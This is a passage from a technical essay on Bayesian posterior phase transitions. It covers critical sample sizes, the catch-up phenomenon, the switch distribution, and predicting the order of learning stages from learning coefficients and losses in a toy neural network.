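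The effect also shows up in applied statistics. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, reexamined a well-known comparison of nine macroeconomic models, in which one model had 99% of the posterior. They resampled the data 1,000 times. In 35% of the resampled datasets, a single model had more than 99% of the posterior, and five different models did so at least once.

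Averaging posterior shares over datasets can hide how the mass divides in each one. Chen and colleagues generate ten datasets at each sample size and plot the average posterior share of each phase. An average of 50% could mean that all ten posteriors are evenly split, or that five have switched completely and five have not switched at all. The averaged curve also rises more gradually than the curve for a typical dataset, so its width would overstate how gradual each switch is.

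The error bars partly indicate whether the individual posteriors are split or all-or-nothing. If all ten were all-or-nothing, an average near 50% would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points, whereas ten evenly split posteriors would have a standard error near zero. Plotting the ten shares separately would be clearer, but some of the variation could still come from the sampler, since each run uses a new random seed for both the sampler and the data.

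Huggins and Miller deliberately average the posteriors from many resampled versions of one dataset. The result, called the bagged posterior, is less likely than the ordinary posterior to put nearly all its mass on an arbitrary solution. When only one dataset is available, the separate resampled posteriors also show roughly how much the posterior would vary between datasets.

### An example with an exact answer

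Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2011), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, discuss two models simple enough to work out in full. The first, N(0,1), is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and has no free parameters. The second, N(μ,1), has an unknown mean μ. Suppose μ has a standard normal prior, each model has prior probability 1/2, and the true mean is 0.1.

These two models behave like two phases of a single larger model. It has an index k, which is 1 or 2, and a parameter μ that matters only when k = 2, so its parameter space consists of a line and an isolated point. Integrating the likelihood times the prior over the point gives half the marginal likelihood of N(0,1), and integrating over the line gives half that of N(μ,1). The ratio of these integrals is the ratio of posterior masses, as it is for two regions of a network's parameter space, except that here no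 one has to choose a boundary. If the model were only N(μ,1) with its continuous prior, without the index, the single value μ = 0 would have no mass and the posterior would narrow around 0.1.

The only inputs to the free energy formula are ΔL = μ²/2 = 0.005 and Δλ = 1/2, the difference between one regular parameter and none. The constant is negligible here because the factors of 2π cancel. The predicted critical sample size therefore solves n/log n = 100, which gives n = 647. Van Erven and colleagues reach the same equation by adding up expected prediction errors.

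For the exact answer, let x̄ be the sample mean. For a given μ, the likelihood of N(μ,1) divided by that of N(0,1) is exp(nμx̄ − nμ²/2). Multiplying by the prior density of μ and integrating gives the Bayes factor, the ratio of the marginal likelihoods:

B = (n + 1)^(−1/2) · exp( n²x̄² / (2(n + 1)) )

Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, gives the reciprocal of this formula, in terms of t = √n·x̄. The larger model has more than half of the posterior when B is greater than 1, which means

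t² > (1 + 1/n)·log(n + 1)

The threshold for t rises slowly, from 2.16 at n = 100 to 2.76 at n = 2,000. A conventional test at the 5% level rejects a mean of zero once t reaches 1.96, whatever the sample size. Robert notes that when t = 1.96 and n = 16,818, N(0,1) has a posterior probability of 95%. The growing complexity penalty causes this disagreement, which is the paradox in his title.

Across datasets, t is normal with mean 0.1·√n and variance 1, so the fraction of datasets in which N(μ,1) leads is a simple normal probability:

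| n | Datasets that have switched |
|---|---|
| 100 | 12% |
| 200 | 19% |
| 647 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 70% |
| 2,000 | 96% |

The formula correctly predicts the sample size at which half the datasets have switched, but the sizes at which individual datasets switch vary very widely. The fraction of datasets that have switched never falls much below 10%, even at small n, and does not reach 90% until n = 1,600. A dataset that has switched can also switch back for a while as more data arrive.

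At n = 647, the posterior is often split between the two solutions, and the split varies across datasets. N(μ,1) has between 10% and 90% of the posterior in 64% of datasets, more than 90% in 22%, and less than 10% in the remaining 14%. Its average share of 52% does not reflect this variation.

The mean of the log-odds crosses zero earlier, near n = 530. To see why, write t as 0.1·√n + Z. Apart from a factor close to 1, the exponent in the Bayes factor is then

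t²/2 = 0.005·n + 0.1·√n·Z + Z²/2

The first term is n·ΔL and the second is the random fluctuation, with s = 0.1. The term Z²/2, which is never negative and averages 1/2, is the improvement in fit that N(μ,1) gets by adjusting μ to the noise in the sample. Since the log-odds grow by 0.0042 per data point, the extra 1/2 makes their mean reach zero almost 120 data points earlier. It does not change the sample size at which half the datasets have switched, which depends on how often t exceeds the threshold, not by how much. A minority of datasets with very large log-odds pull up the mean.

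The Z²/2 term also explains why the normal approximation works poorly at small n. Without it, the predicted fraction of switched datasets at n = 100 would be 4% instead of 12%.

Oelrich and colleagues derive the exact variance of the log Bayes factor for linear regression with known noise, which covers this example. One part of the variance depends on how far apart the models' best predictions are, and the other on the flexibility they do not share. Here these parts are 0.01·n and 1/2, again apart from a factor close to 1, so the standard deviation at n = 647 is 2.6. The variance does not depend directly on how far either model is from the truth.

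### Equal losses but different predictions

If two phases have the same expected loss, the term n·ΔL vanishes. Wang and Murfet conclude that the posterior then favors the phase with the lower learning coefficient, by Δλ·log n. Their argument sets the difference in empirical loss to zero. This suits their experiment, in which they train small transformers to classify bracket sequences and two different algorithms fit the training data perfectly.

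When two phases have equal expected losses, the posterior eventually switches to the simpler one only if they also make the same predictions. If their predictions differ, their empirical losses still differ at random, and the fluctuation s·√n eventually exceeds the simpler phase's advantage of Δλ·log n. If Δλ = 1.5, s = 0.2 and the constant is ignored, the simpler phase leads in 95% of datasets at n = 1,000 but only 54% at n = 1,000,000, and this share tends to 50% as n grows.

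Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, show that the posterior can strongly favor one of two equally wrong models. In their example, the coin is fair, but one model gives heads a 40% chance and the other 60%. Because the models are equally wrong and have no free parameters, only sampling noise can separate them. With 1,000 tosses, both models have at least 1% of the posterior in 27% of datasets. With a million tosses, both do in fewer than 1% of datasets. In the rest, one model has over 99%, and it is equally likely to be either one.

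When one model has only slightly lower loss than the other, the posterior needs many observations to favor it reliably. When Yang and Zhu change the 40% model to 42%, it becomes the better of the two, but with 1,000 coin tosses the worse model still gets more than 99% of the posterior probability in about 15% of datasets.

Sampling noise also changes the free energy itself. The usual expansion assumes relatively finite variance, which fails when equally good parameters make different predictions. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, derive the average free energy for a finite number of such solutions:

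E[F_n] = n·L(w₀) − μ·√n + λ̂·log n − (m̂ − 1)·log log n + O(1)

Here μ measures how much the posterior gains by concentrating on whichever solution fits the sample best. It is not the Gaussian mean from the previous example. With two solutions, the difference between their total empirical losses is approximately normal with standard deviation s·√n. The smaller total is on average s·√n/√(2π) below their common mean, so μ = s/√(2π). The coefficients λ̂ and m̂ are averages over the solutions, weighted by how often each has the lowest empirical loss.

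The example is a curve, symmetric around x = 0, that rises from 0 to 1, stays flat and falls back to 0. The model is a single sigmoid, σ(ax + b), which can rise or fall but not both. It has two best solutions, at (a, b) = (5.13, 7.71) and (−5.13, 7.71). The first follows the rise and misses the fall, and the second does the reverse. By symmetry they have equal expected losses, and both have λ = 1.

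Each dataset breaks the symmetry. If more of its points lie near the left end, the rising sigmoid has the lower empirical loss and most of the posterior mass. With Nagayasu and Watanabe's noise standard deviation of 0.2, μ is about 1.8. At n = 100, the √n term therefore lowers the free energy by about 18, while the log n term adds only 4.6. The log-odds between the two solutions have a standard deviation of about 44 at this sample size, so only 4% of datasets give both solutions more than 10% of the mass.

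To test the formula, Nagayasu and Watanabe averaged the free energy over at least 10,000 datasets at each of six sample sizes from 100 to 600. The difference between theory and experiment stayed roughly constant as n grew, consistent with the formula's bounded O(1) term.

The same effect occurs within the pentagon phase of the running example, because a pentagon can ignore any one of the six inputs. All six versions have the same expected loss but make different predictions. The posterior favors the version whose ignored input contributes least to the sample. The hexagon gets no such benefit, because rearranging its arrows does not change the error on any data point. Chen and colleagues assume relatively finite variance within each region, but the pentagon region contains all six versions and does not satisfy this assumption.

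On the loss scale used to predict the switch at n = 601, μ is about 0.23 for the six pentagons. This lowers the pentagon's free energy by about 5.5 at n = 601 and would delay the switch to about n = 980 with the prior-only constant. That constant leaves out the curvature and volume terms, which make the switch earlier, so the estimate of 601 omits large corrections in both directions.

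## What happens to prediction error at the switch

Predictions for new data improve when the posterior moves from the pentagon to the hexagon, and the free energy formula gives the size and timing of the improvement. The formula also implies that the posterior switches late, since the hexagon predicts better from about 73 data points but has less than half of the posterior probability until there are 601.

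### Free energy as accumulated loss

A Bayesian prediction for a new data point x is the average of p(x|w) over the posterior. Multiplying the likelihood by p(x|w) gives the likelihood of a sample that also contains x, so the average is a ratio of two marginal likelihoods:

p(x | sample) = Z_(n+1) / Z_n

Minus the logarithm of this probability is the log loss on the new point, which equals F_(n+1) − F_n. The Bayes generalization loss G_n is the expected value of this loss over new data points. Averaging over samples as well gives

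E[G_n] = E[F_(n+1)] − E[F_n]

This identity holds exactly for any prior and sample size. Since F_0 is zero, the expected free energy at n is the sum of the expected losses at sample sizes 0 to n − 1. Free energy is the total loss from predicting the data points one at a time, each from the ones before it. The posterior odds between two models therefore depend exponentially on the difference between their cumulative losses, as van Erven and colleagues point out.

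Within one phase, the free energy is about n·L + λ log n + c. Going from n to n + 1 adds L + λ·log(1 + 1/n), so

E[G_n] ≈ L + λ/n

The first term is the loss of the phase's best parameter. The second is the added loss from estimating that parameter from n data points, and it is larger for more complex phases. The constant c cancels, so the prior has no effect at this level of approximation. Subtracting one expansion from another does not prove this result, because a bounded remainder could still change by more than λ/n between n and n + 1. Watanabe proved it separately, and Nagayasu and Watanabe state it with a further term, −(m − 1)/(n log n), which is zero for phases with multiplicity 1.

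### The size of the drop

The free energy of the whole posterior is close to the lower of the two phases' curves. It therefore has a kink where they cross, and the loss, which is its slope, falls there by

ΔL − Δλ/n

For the switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at n = 601, the terms are as follows:

| Phase | L | λ/n | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 0.01165 | 0.08039 |
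| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 0.01414 | 0.06233 |

The expected loss falls by 0.018, or 22%. The best hexagon's loss is 0.0206 lower than the best pentagon's, but the hexagon's parameters are harder to estimate at this sample size, which offsets 0.0025 of that gain. The offset shrinks as the sample grows. When Δc = 0, the expected loss falls by (1 − 1/log n)ΔL, which is 84% of ΔL for a switch at n = 445 and 93% for a switch at n = 1,000,000.

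The log-odds also grow by ΔL − Δλ/n per data point, and this rate determines the width of the switch. If the width is the number of data points over which the new solution's share of the posterior mass rises from 10% to 90%, the drop multiplied by the width is always about 4.39 nats (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits). Switches with smaller drops are therefore more gradual. A drop of 0.1 nats takes about 44 data points, and a drop of 0.001 nats takes about 4,400.

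### Why the jump becomes a slope

While both phases have substantial mass, the prediction is a mixture. If q is the share of β, the probability of a new point x is (1 − q)·p_α(x) + q·p_β(x), where p_α and p_β are the predictions from each phase alone. The function −log is convex, which means that its value at an average is never above the average of its values:

−log[(1 − q)·p_α(x) + q·p_β(x)] ≤ −(1 − q)·log p_α(x) − q·log p_β(x)

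This holds for every x, so it also holds for the expected loss. When the posterior is split between two phases, its expected loss is at most the weighted average of their losses. The loss therefore cannot rise above that of the worse phase during the switch, however different the two solutions are.

Mixing the phases reduces the loss by roughly ½·q·(1 − q) times the mean squared difference between their log losses on a data point. For the pentagon and the hexagon, that mean square is about 0.03, so an even split reduces the loss by about 0.004. The midpoint between their losses is 0.071, and the mixture's loss is about 0.068. The loss still falls throughout the switch, because in this case giving the hexagon more weight always improves prediction.

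Averaging over datasets spreads the drop over an even wider range of n, because individual datasets switch at different sizes. The hexagon's average share rises from 10% to 90% between about n = 340 and n = 990, while the average loss falls from about 0.088 to 0.059. Slightly less than half of that fall would have happened without the switch, because the pentagon's λ/n term shrinks from 0.021 to 0.007. An averaged learning curve would therefore be somewhat steeper over this range, with no visible step.

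Mixing also explains an odd result for solutions with equal expected losses. Nagayasu and Watanabe find that if the solutions make different predictions, the average generalization loss is

E[G_n] = L(w₀) − μ/(2√n) + o(1/√n)

provided that it has an expansion of this kind at all. The Bayesian prediction is thus better on average than the best single parameter. With two solutions, the improvement comes from the datasets in which the posterior is split between them. The fraction of such datasets shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the average benefit shrinks with it.

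For example, the pentagon has six versions, which ignore different inputs. With μ = 0.23, mixing them lowers the pentagon phase's average loss by about 0.005 at n = 601, so the average drop to the hexagon would be about 0.013 instead of 0.018.

### Better prediction comes before dominance

Phase β has the lower expected loss once L_β + λ_β/n is below L_α + λ_α/n. This happens at

n = Δλ/ΔL = r

which is also the sample size at which the log-odds of β stop falling and begin to rise. The switch comes later because the posterior depends on each phase's total loss so far, and β has predicted worse up to this point. With Δc = 0 the switch is at n = r·log n, so the delay is a factor of log n.

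At n = r the free energy of β is higher than that of α by

Δλ·(log r − 1) + Δc

This is the deficit that β has to recover before the two phases have equal mass. For the pentagon and the hexagon, r is 73 and the deficit is 4.9 + 2.8 = 7.7 nats, so the odds against the hexagon are about 2,200 to 1 when it starts to predict better. It recovers the deficit over the next 528 data points, at an average of 0.015 nats per point. The value of 73 is rough because the λ/n terms are larger than the losses at that sample size, which makes the expansion inaccurate. The deficit also depends on the constant term, which here is the prior-only one.

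The Gaussian comparison of N(0,1) with N(μ,1), where the true mean is 0.1, allows an exact check. Van Erven and colleagues explain the start of the delay in terms of estimation error. Estimating the mean from n points has an expected squared error of 1/n, while always guessing zero has a squared error of 0.01, so estimation is better after n = 100. The exact marginal likelihoods put the crossing at n = 98. N(μ,1) does not have the larger share in half of all datasets until n = 647. Between 100 and 647, the larger model predicts better but the smaller one usually has more of the posterior. (One sentence of the 2011 preprint has the two models the wrong way round here, but its calculation gives this order.)

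The delay adds little prediction error in this example. The formula gives a deficit of only 1.8 nats, so in a typical dataset the averaged prediction gives some weight to N(μ,1) throughout.

### The catch-up phenomenon

The delay in switching can add much more prediction error when the models differ by many parameters. Erven, Rooij and Grünwald (2007) named this delay the catch-up phenomenon in *Catching Up Faster in Bayesian Model Selection and Model Averaging*, and proposed that it explains why Bayesian methods sometimes converge slowly.

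In a later demonstration, Van Erven and colleagues used two Markov models to predict the text of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* one character at a time, and plotted the difference between the models' total log losses. The first-order model predicts each character from the one before it, and the second-order model uses the previous two. The book has 84 distinct symbols, so the first model has 6,972 parameters and the second has 585,648. Both have uniform priors. The first-order model predicts better for about 26,000 characters and builds up a lead of 7,200 bits. The second-order model predicts better from then on, but doesn't make up the difference until about character 58,000.

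Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model's predictions by its posterior probability, follows the first-order model almost exactly until the switch. The posterior odds against the second-order model reach 2 to the power of 7,200. For 32,000 characters the average therefore predicts worse than the second-order model, by a mean of 0.22 bits per character. In an earlier version of the paper, van Erven and colleagues found the same pattern in *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. The second-order model predicted better from about 100,000 characters, but it had a deficit of 40,000 bits to make up, and the posterior switched to it only near 310,000.

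The asymptotic formula would be useless here because it gives a complexity penalty of about 3 million nats (half the difference in the number of parameters, about 289,000, times log 58,000), while the real deficit never exceeds about 5,000. Most of the 7,056 possible pairs of characters rarely or never occur in English, so most of the second model's parameters have no effect on its predictions. The delay is a factor of only 2.2, compared with log n = 11. However, the catch-up phenomenon does not depend on the expansion or on independent data, because the link between posterior odds and cumulative loss is exact.

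With two models and equal prior probabilities, the total loss of model averaging is at most one bit above that of the better model, whatever the data. But on *Alice*, a forecaster who changed models at character 26,000 would have had a total loss thousands of bits lower than either model's.

### Averaging over sequences of models

The switch distribution is a Bayesian method that puts a prior on schedules instead of on models, as ordinary averaging does. Each schedule lists the models to use and the sample sizes at which to change from one to the next. A schedule makes a definite prediction for each new data point, so it has a likelihood, and Bayes' theorem gives posterior weights for the schedules. Each model continues to learn from all the data, even while a schedule is using a different one.

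In one of the priors that van Erven and colleagues suggest, schedules with m entries have a total prior probability of 2^(−m), divided among the possible models and switching times. The probability that the first change comes at data point t is 1/(t(t − 1)). The schedule that starts with the first-order model and changes at character 26,000 has a prior probability of about 2^(−33). The total loss of the switch distribution on *Alice* is therefore at most about 33 bits higher than this schedule's, which is negligible compared with the 7,200 bits saved. Schedules that never change have a combined prior probability of one half and amount to ordinary model averaging, so the switch distribution is at most one bit worse than averaging on any data. The basic version takes computing time proportional to the number of data points times the number of models.

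The prior penalty on a schedule matters more when the switch is small. The same prior would penalize a change from the pentagon to the hexagon at exactly n = 73 by about 11 nats, more than the 7.7 nats lost to the delay. Changes at nearby sample sizes would do almost as well, and their probabilities add up, so the switch distribution would probably still predict better overall, but only by a few nats.

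The first of the two main kinds of result that Van Erven and colleagues prove concerns cumulative risk, the total expected log loss in excess of that of the true distribution. If the truth lies in one of the models and that model has d parameters, this total is about (d/2)·log n, the sum of the λ/n terms, and ordinary Bayesian averaging already achieves the best possible growth rate. When no model contains the truth but larger and larger models approximate it arbitrarily well, the cumulative risk of Bayesian averaging typically exceeds the best possible rate by a factor of order log n. In the same setting, one version of the switch distribution has a worst-case cumulative risk that grows no faster than that of any model selection rule, even one that knows the true distribution.

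That theorem requires that the data be independent draws, that the number of candidate models grow at most polynomially with n, and that the risk of the competing rule grow faster than (log n)². The schedules must also include "frozen" copies of each model that stop learning at some point, because a model's expected loss occasionally rises for a while as data accumulate. Including these copies multiplies the computing time by about n. A faster version freezes models only at exponentially spaced times, and its guarantee holds to within a constant factor.

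The second result is consistency. If one of the models contains the truth, its posterior probability tends to 1, except possibly for a set of true parameters with prior probability zero. The proof requires conditions only slightly stronger than those for ordinary Bayesian model selection.

Their simulations compare the switch distribution with Bayesian averaging, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) and Akaike's criterion (AIC), which penalizes each parameter by one nat regardless of sample size. In the first experiment, the data are noisy samples from a cubic curve, and the candidate models are polynomials of degree 0 to 6. After 1,000 data points, AIC has the lowest cumulative risk, followed by the faster versions of the switch distribution, with BIC and Bayesian averaging last. But AIC performs worst over roughly the first 100 points, and it often picks too high a degree even with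 plenty of data. All the cumulative risks are small, around 20 bits. When the true curve is a step function, which no polynomial matches, the gap between the other methods and BIC and Bayesian averaging is much larger.

### The limit for a single prediction

When the cumulative risk is low, the instantaneous risk, which is the risk at a particular n, can still be high, but such exceptions become rare. In the *Alice* example, a delay in switching of a few hundred characters would hardly change the cumulative risk, but predictions during the delay would still be worse than necessary.

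Yuhong Yang's 2005 theorem limits how far any method can shorten the delay. In linear regression, no method for choosing between models can be consistent and also achieve the best possible rate for the worst-case instantaneous risk. The Gaussian example shows why. AIC chooses N(μ,1) when t²/2 is greater than 1, where t is √n times the sample mean. With a true mean of 0.1, the average of t²/2 reaches 1 at n = 100, which is where N(μ,1) starts to predict better. But if the true mean is zero, t²/2 still exceeds 1 in 16% of datasets, however large n is.

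Avoiding such errors in the long run requires a threshold for t that rises without limit as n grows. At any given n, a true mean slightly too small to reach the threshold therefore usually goes undetected. For Bayesian model selection, the threshold for t² is about log n, so this happens when the square of the mean is slightly below (log n)/n. Guessing zero then gives a squared error of about (log n)/n, whereas estimating the mean would have given 1/n.

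The switch distribution comes close to the limit. *Almost the Best of Three Worlds* (van der Pas and Grünwald, 2014) studies a simplified version that changes at most once, from the smaller of two nested models to the larger, at a sample size that is a power of two. The paper proves that, for exponential families (a broad class of standard models that includes the normal distributions), the worst-case risk after selecting a model is at most of order (log log n)/n. At n = 1,000,000, log n is 13.8 and log log n is 2.6. These growth rates have unknown constant factors, so the figures do not give the actual risks, but they indicate that little further improvement is possible.

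Restricting switches to powers of two also lowers the penalty for switching. In one of the paper's examples, a switch at n = 64 has a prior probability of 1/56, which gives a penalty of 4.0 nats. Under the prior that spreads its mass over every sample size, the penalty for switching at exactly n = 64 is 8.3 nats.

If none of the models contains the truth, Yang's conflict does not arise in the same way. Van Erven and colleagues show that, in many such problems, averaging the switch distribution's predictions from all sample sizes up to n achieves the best instantaneous rate up to a constant factor. They expect the unaveraged predictions to do so too, but have not proved it.

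### Is the delay a defect?

If a model and its parameters are drawn from the prior and then used to generate the data, no method has a lower expected total log loss than Bayesian averaging. A long delay before the switch therefore occurs only in cases that are unlikely under the prior, or when the prior describes the problem poorly. In the Gaussian example, the prior probability of a mean within 0.1 of zero is only 8%. With a mean near 1, the posterior would usually switch after a few data points.

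Van Erven and colleagues blame slow convergence on the implicit assumption that one model predicts best at all sample sizes. Strictly, the prior assumes that one model is true, and a true model can still predict worse at small sample sizes. In the Gaussian example, N(μ,1) is true from the start but predicts worse for the first 97 data points. Van Erven and colleagues agree that a Bayesian should not be surprised by slow convergence when no model contains the truth, because the prior gave that situation probability zero. A Bayesian could respond by choosing a richer prior, but they reply that it is often unclear which one to use, and that some such priors make Bayesian inference inconsistent.

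Murray, in *Discussion on the paper*, attributes the delay in *Alice* to the second-order model's uniform prior. This prior treats every pair of preceding characters as a separate problem, so after a rare pair the model predicts almost at random, no matter how much it has learned from other pairs. Murray tried a standard smoothed version, which falls back on shorter contexts when a pair is rare. It predicted better than both Markov models from the first few characters on, and the catch-up phenomenon disappeared. It also beat the switch distribution by about 50,000 bits over the first half of the book, roughly seven times the switch distribution's gain over ordinary averaging. This evidence seems decisive for *Alice*, but Murray accepts that the phenomenon may be hard to avoid in applications where people know less about what a good prior looks like.

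Robert and Nicolas Chopin, in a discussion of van Erven and colleagues, object that the switch distribution is not a genuine Bayesian change-point model. Such a model would fit each component only to its own portion of the data, whereas the switch distribution uses all past data for every component and so, in their view, uses the data twice. The objection is weaker because, as van der Pas and Grünwald stress, the source of the data stays the same at the switch and only which model predicts better changes. A larger model that started learning only at the switch would lose the advantage that justified switching to it. The switch distribution is also a single probability distribution over whole data sequences, and its predictions follow by ordinary conditioning.

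Changing the prior can shorten the delay for two phases of a network, but it cannot remove the delay without also removing the switch. The log-odds of β are lowest at n = r, the sample size at which β begins to predict better than α. By this formula, every switch to a more accurate and more complex phase therefore comes after that phase begins to predict better. A prior that eliminates the deficit also eliminates the switch, much as with Murray's smoothed model. A weaker change, doubling the standard deviation of the prior on the toy network's parameters, cuts Δc from 2.75 to 0.69 but moves the predicted switch only from 601 to 485, while the hexagon still begins to predict better at about 73.

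## Predicting the order of stages in a learning curve

A network with many phases has many critical sample sizes, because each pair of phases can have one. Four phases form six pairs, and 18 phases form 153. Few of these critical sizes appear in the learning curve, because most local switches happen between phases that hold almost no posterior mass. The stages of learning depend on the global switches, which change the dominant phase.

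### Following the lowest curve

One can predict the stages from λ, L and c for every known phase by calculating n·L + λ log n + c over the sample sizes of interest and finding the phase with the lowest value at each n. These lowest values form a curve called the lower envelope, and each of its corners is a global switch.

The four polygon solutions of the running example have these crossings, with λ = 5 for 4+ and the prior terms as the constants:

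| Local switch | n without constants | n with constants | Dominant phase at that n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5+ to 6 | none | 202 | 4+ |
| 4+ to 5 | 327 | about 380 | changes from 4+ to 5 |
| 4+ to 6 | 370 | 462 | 5 |
| 4+ to 5+ | 516 | 561 | 5 |
| 5 to 6 | 445 | 601 | changes from 5 to 6 |
| 5 to 5+ | about 1,590 | about 1,590 | 6 |

At n = 150, the order from lowest to highest free energy is 4+, 5, 5+, 6. By n = 2,000, the order has reversed. Each of the six pairs has swapped once, but only two of the swaps are global.

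The other four crossings have almost no visible effect. When 4+ and the hexagon cross at n = 462, both have a free energy of 80.8, but the pentagon's is 78.3, so it already holds about 85% of the posterior. When 5+ overtakes 5 at about n = 1,590, both have free energies about 19 units above the hexagon's, so each holds less than a hundred-millionth of the posterior.

### Phases as straight lines

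The sequence is easier to see without the constants. Dividing the free energy by log n then gives

F/log n = λ + L·t, where t = n/log n

Each phase is now a straight line in t with intercept λ and slope L. Since t increases with n for n > e, reading off the lowest line at each t from left to right gives the stages in order.

A line can become the lowest only by crossing the current lowest line from above, so it must have a lower slope and a higher starting point. Each newly dominant phase therefore has lower loss and higher λ than the one before. Two straight lines cross only once, so a phase that has lost dominance never regains it. These results must hold if the constants are negligible and the free energy formula is valid.

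We can find the order of the phases without drawing the lines. Starting from the simplest phase, we calculate Δλ/ΔL for every phase with lower loss. The phase with the smallest ratio is the next leader, and that ratio is the value of t at the switch. From 4+, the ratios are 56 for the pentagon, 63 for the hexagon and 83 for 5+, so the pentagon comes next. From the pentagon, they are 73 for the hexagon and 216 for 5+, so the hexagon follows. No phase has lower loss than the hexagon, so the sequence ends there.

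Arlot and Massart (2008), in *Data-driven Calibration of Penalties for Least-Squares Regression*, prove that a procedure of this kind finds the whole sequence for any finite list of models. They choose among regression models by minimizing the empirical error plus K times a complexity penalty, and they need the chosen model for every value of K. Setting K = log n/n makes their problem the same as this one. Their algorithm starts at K = 0, which corresponds to an infinite sample, and works back toward simpler models. With N candidates there are at most N − 1 switches, and finding them requires computing at most on the order of N² ratios.

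### The convex hull

The same rule can be shown geometrically by plotting each phase as a point, with λ on the horizontal axis and L on the vertical axis. Points with the same value of λ + L·t lie on a line with slope −1/t. The dominant phase is the first point such a line touches as it moves in from the lower left. At small n, the line is steep and touches the simplest phase first. As n grows, the line flattens and the first point it touches shifts to phases with lower loss.

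Only corners on the lower-left side of the points' convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all, can be touched first. A phase inside the hull never dominates, even if every simpler phase has higher loss and every more accurate phase is more complex. In optimization, such a solution is called efficient but "unsupported" (*Augmenting Bi-objective Branch and Bound by Scalarization-Based Information*, 2023).

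The pentagon is on the hull by a small margin. Its loss at λ = 7 is 0.0687, while the straight line from 4+ to the hexagon has a loss of 0.0722 there. If the pentagon's loss were above 0.0722, the posterior would go directly from 4+ to the hexagon at n = 370. The 5+ solution is not on the hull because the hexagon has the same λ and a lower loss.

Chen and colleagues derive the shape of the hull from two successive switches. Suppose that the first occurs at n₁ and the second at a larger n₂, both with Δc = 0. Because n/log n is increasing, Δλ₁/ΔL₁ must be smaller than Δλ₂/ΔL₂, and therefore

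ΔL₁/Δλ₁ > ΔL₂/Δλ₂

Each further unit of complexity reduces the loss by less, so the path through the points gets flatter. The reduction per unit of λ is 0.0177 from 4+ to 5 and 0.0137 from 5 to 6. But the posterior does not necessarily follow a path that flattens. The path from 4+ to 5 to 5+ also flattens, with reductions of 0.0177 and then 0.0046 per unit of λ, but 5+ never dominates.

### Skipped phases

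A version of the network with five inputs skips a phase. The plain square, which ignores the fifth input, has a loss of 0.0667. Giving that input a positive bias turns the square into 4+ and lowers the loss to 0.0567, while the pentagon has a loss of 0.0158. Because the loss is not analytic at the squares, Chen and colleagues list four possible complexity coefficients for each, ranging from 4 to 5.5 for the plain square and from 5 to 6.5 for 4+. If the coefficient for 4+ is 1 higher in each case, 4+ would overtake the plain square at n = 647. The pentagon overtakes the plain square by n = 345 at the latest, so 4+ never dominates the posterior. Posterior samples are consistent with this.

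The 18 known families for six inputs include 15 kinds of square. The squares differ in how many of the two inputs without an arrow have a positive bias, and in how many corners are dead, meaning that a very negative bias keeps the output at zero. If we use the numerical estimates of λ for all 18 families and leave out the constants, only six families are on the hull: the squares with four, two, one and no dead corners, the pentagon and the hexagon. The five switches come at about n = 63, 110, 225, 329 and 382. These numbers are rough, because some of the estimates have standard deviations above 1 and the formula is unreliable at such small samples, but they still suggest that the other 12 families would never dominate.

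On these estimates, 4+ is one of the skipped phases. It leads at first in the four-polygon example only because the list leaves out the plain square, whose estimated coefficient is 0.46 lower. If we add the plain square with λ = 4.54, keep λ = 5 for 4+, and include the prior terms, the pentagon overtakes the plain square at about n = 384, before 4+ would at about n = 400. The plain square replaces 4+ as the first stage, but the switch to the pentagon moves by only a few data points. The drop in loss at that switch increases from 0.030 to 0.036.

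### What the constants can change

Including constants adds a term c/log n to each line, which is then no longer straight. Each phase now has three coordinates, λ, L and c, and the dominant phase minimizes λ log n + nL + c. A phase inside the convex hull of these points still cannot dominate. But being on the hull is no longer enough, because the weights (log n, n, 1) follow a single curve as n changes and may never reach values that give that phase the smallest sum.

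Constants can remove a stage. The pentagon's largest lead over its closest competitor is only 2.5 units, at n = 462. If the pentagon's constant were more than 2.5 units higher, the posterior would go straight from 4+ to the hexagon.

Changes in the constant terms can also add a stage. The 5+ solution comes closest to having the lowest free energy at n = 601, where it is 5.4 units above the minimum. Lowering its constant by slightly more than 5.4 would give it a short stage between the pentagon and the hexagon. A change of this size is plausible, since including the curvature and volume terms changes the limiting Δc between the pentagon and the hexagon by about 7.5.

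The constants can also change the order of the phases. Suppose phase β has a loss 0.01 lower than phase α's, a λ 3 higher and a constant 13 lower. Then β dominates until about n = 110, α from there to about 637, and β again afterward. The switch at 110 goes to a solution with higher loss and lower complexity, which could not happen without the constants. The Type-B transitions in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* are similar, except that the loss stays the same.

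### The predicted learning curve

Combining the lower envelope with the expected loss within each phase, L + λ/n, gives this curve for the four polygons:

| Sample sizes | Dominant phase | Expected loss at the start | Expected loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 to 380 | 4+ | 0.129 | 0.117 |
| 380 to 601 | 5 | 0.087 | 0.080 |
| 601 to 2,000 | 6 | 0.062 | 0.052 |

The loss drops by 0.030 at the first switch and 0.018 at the second. After that it approaches 0.048, the loss of the best hexagon.

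The actual curve would hardly show these steps, because both switches are gradual. The pentagon's share relative to 4+ rises from 10% to 90% between n = 307 and n = 453, and the hexagon's share relative to the pentagon reaches 10% by n = 477. The pentagon stage therefore has almost no flat part. Weighting each phase's expected loss by its posterior share gives 0.118, 0.097, 0.081, 0.071, 0.063 and 0.059 from n = 300 to n = 800 in steps of 100. Mixing the predictions lowers these values slightly. The decline slows steadily and looks like a single smooth curve.

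A learning curve may therefore lack visible plateaus, even when the sequence of dominant phases is certain. The switches may also be unevenly spaced, since their positions depend on the ratios Δλ/ΔL.

The stages may also differ from those of a training run, in which the dataset stays fixed and an algorithm such as stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts the parameters step by step. Chen and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 data points and observed transitions from 4+ to 5 and from 5 to 5+, but never from 5 to 6. At that sample size the posterior strongly favors the hexagon and gives the pentagon about 30 times as much mass as 5+. A posterior can shift its mass between distant regions, but SGD has to move through the parameters in between.

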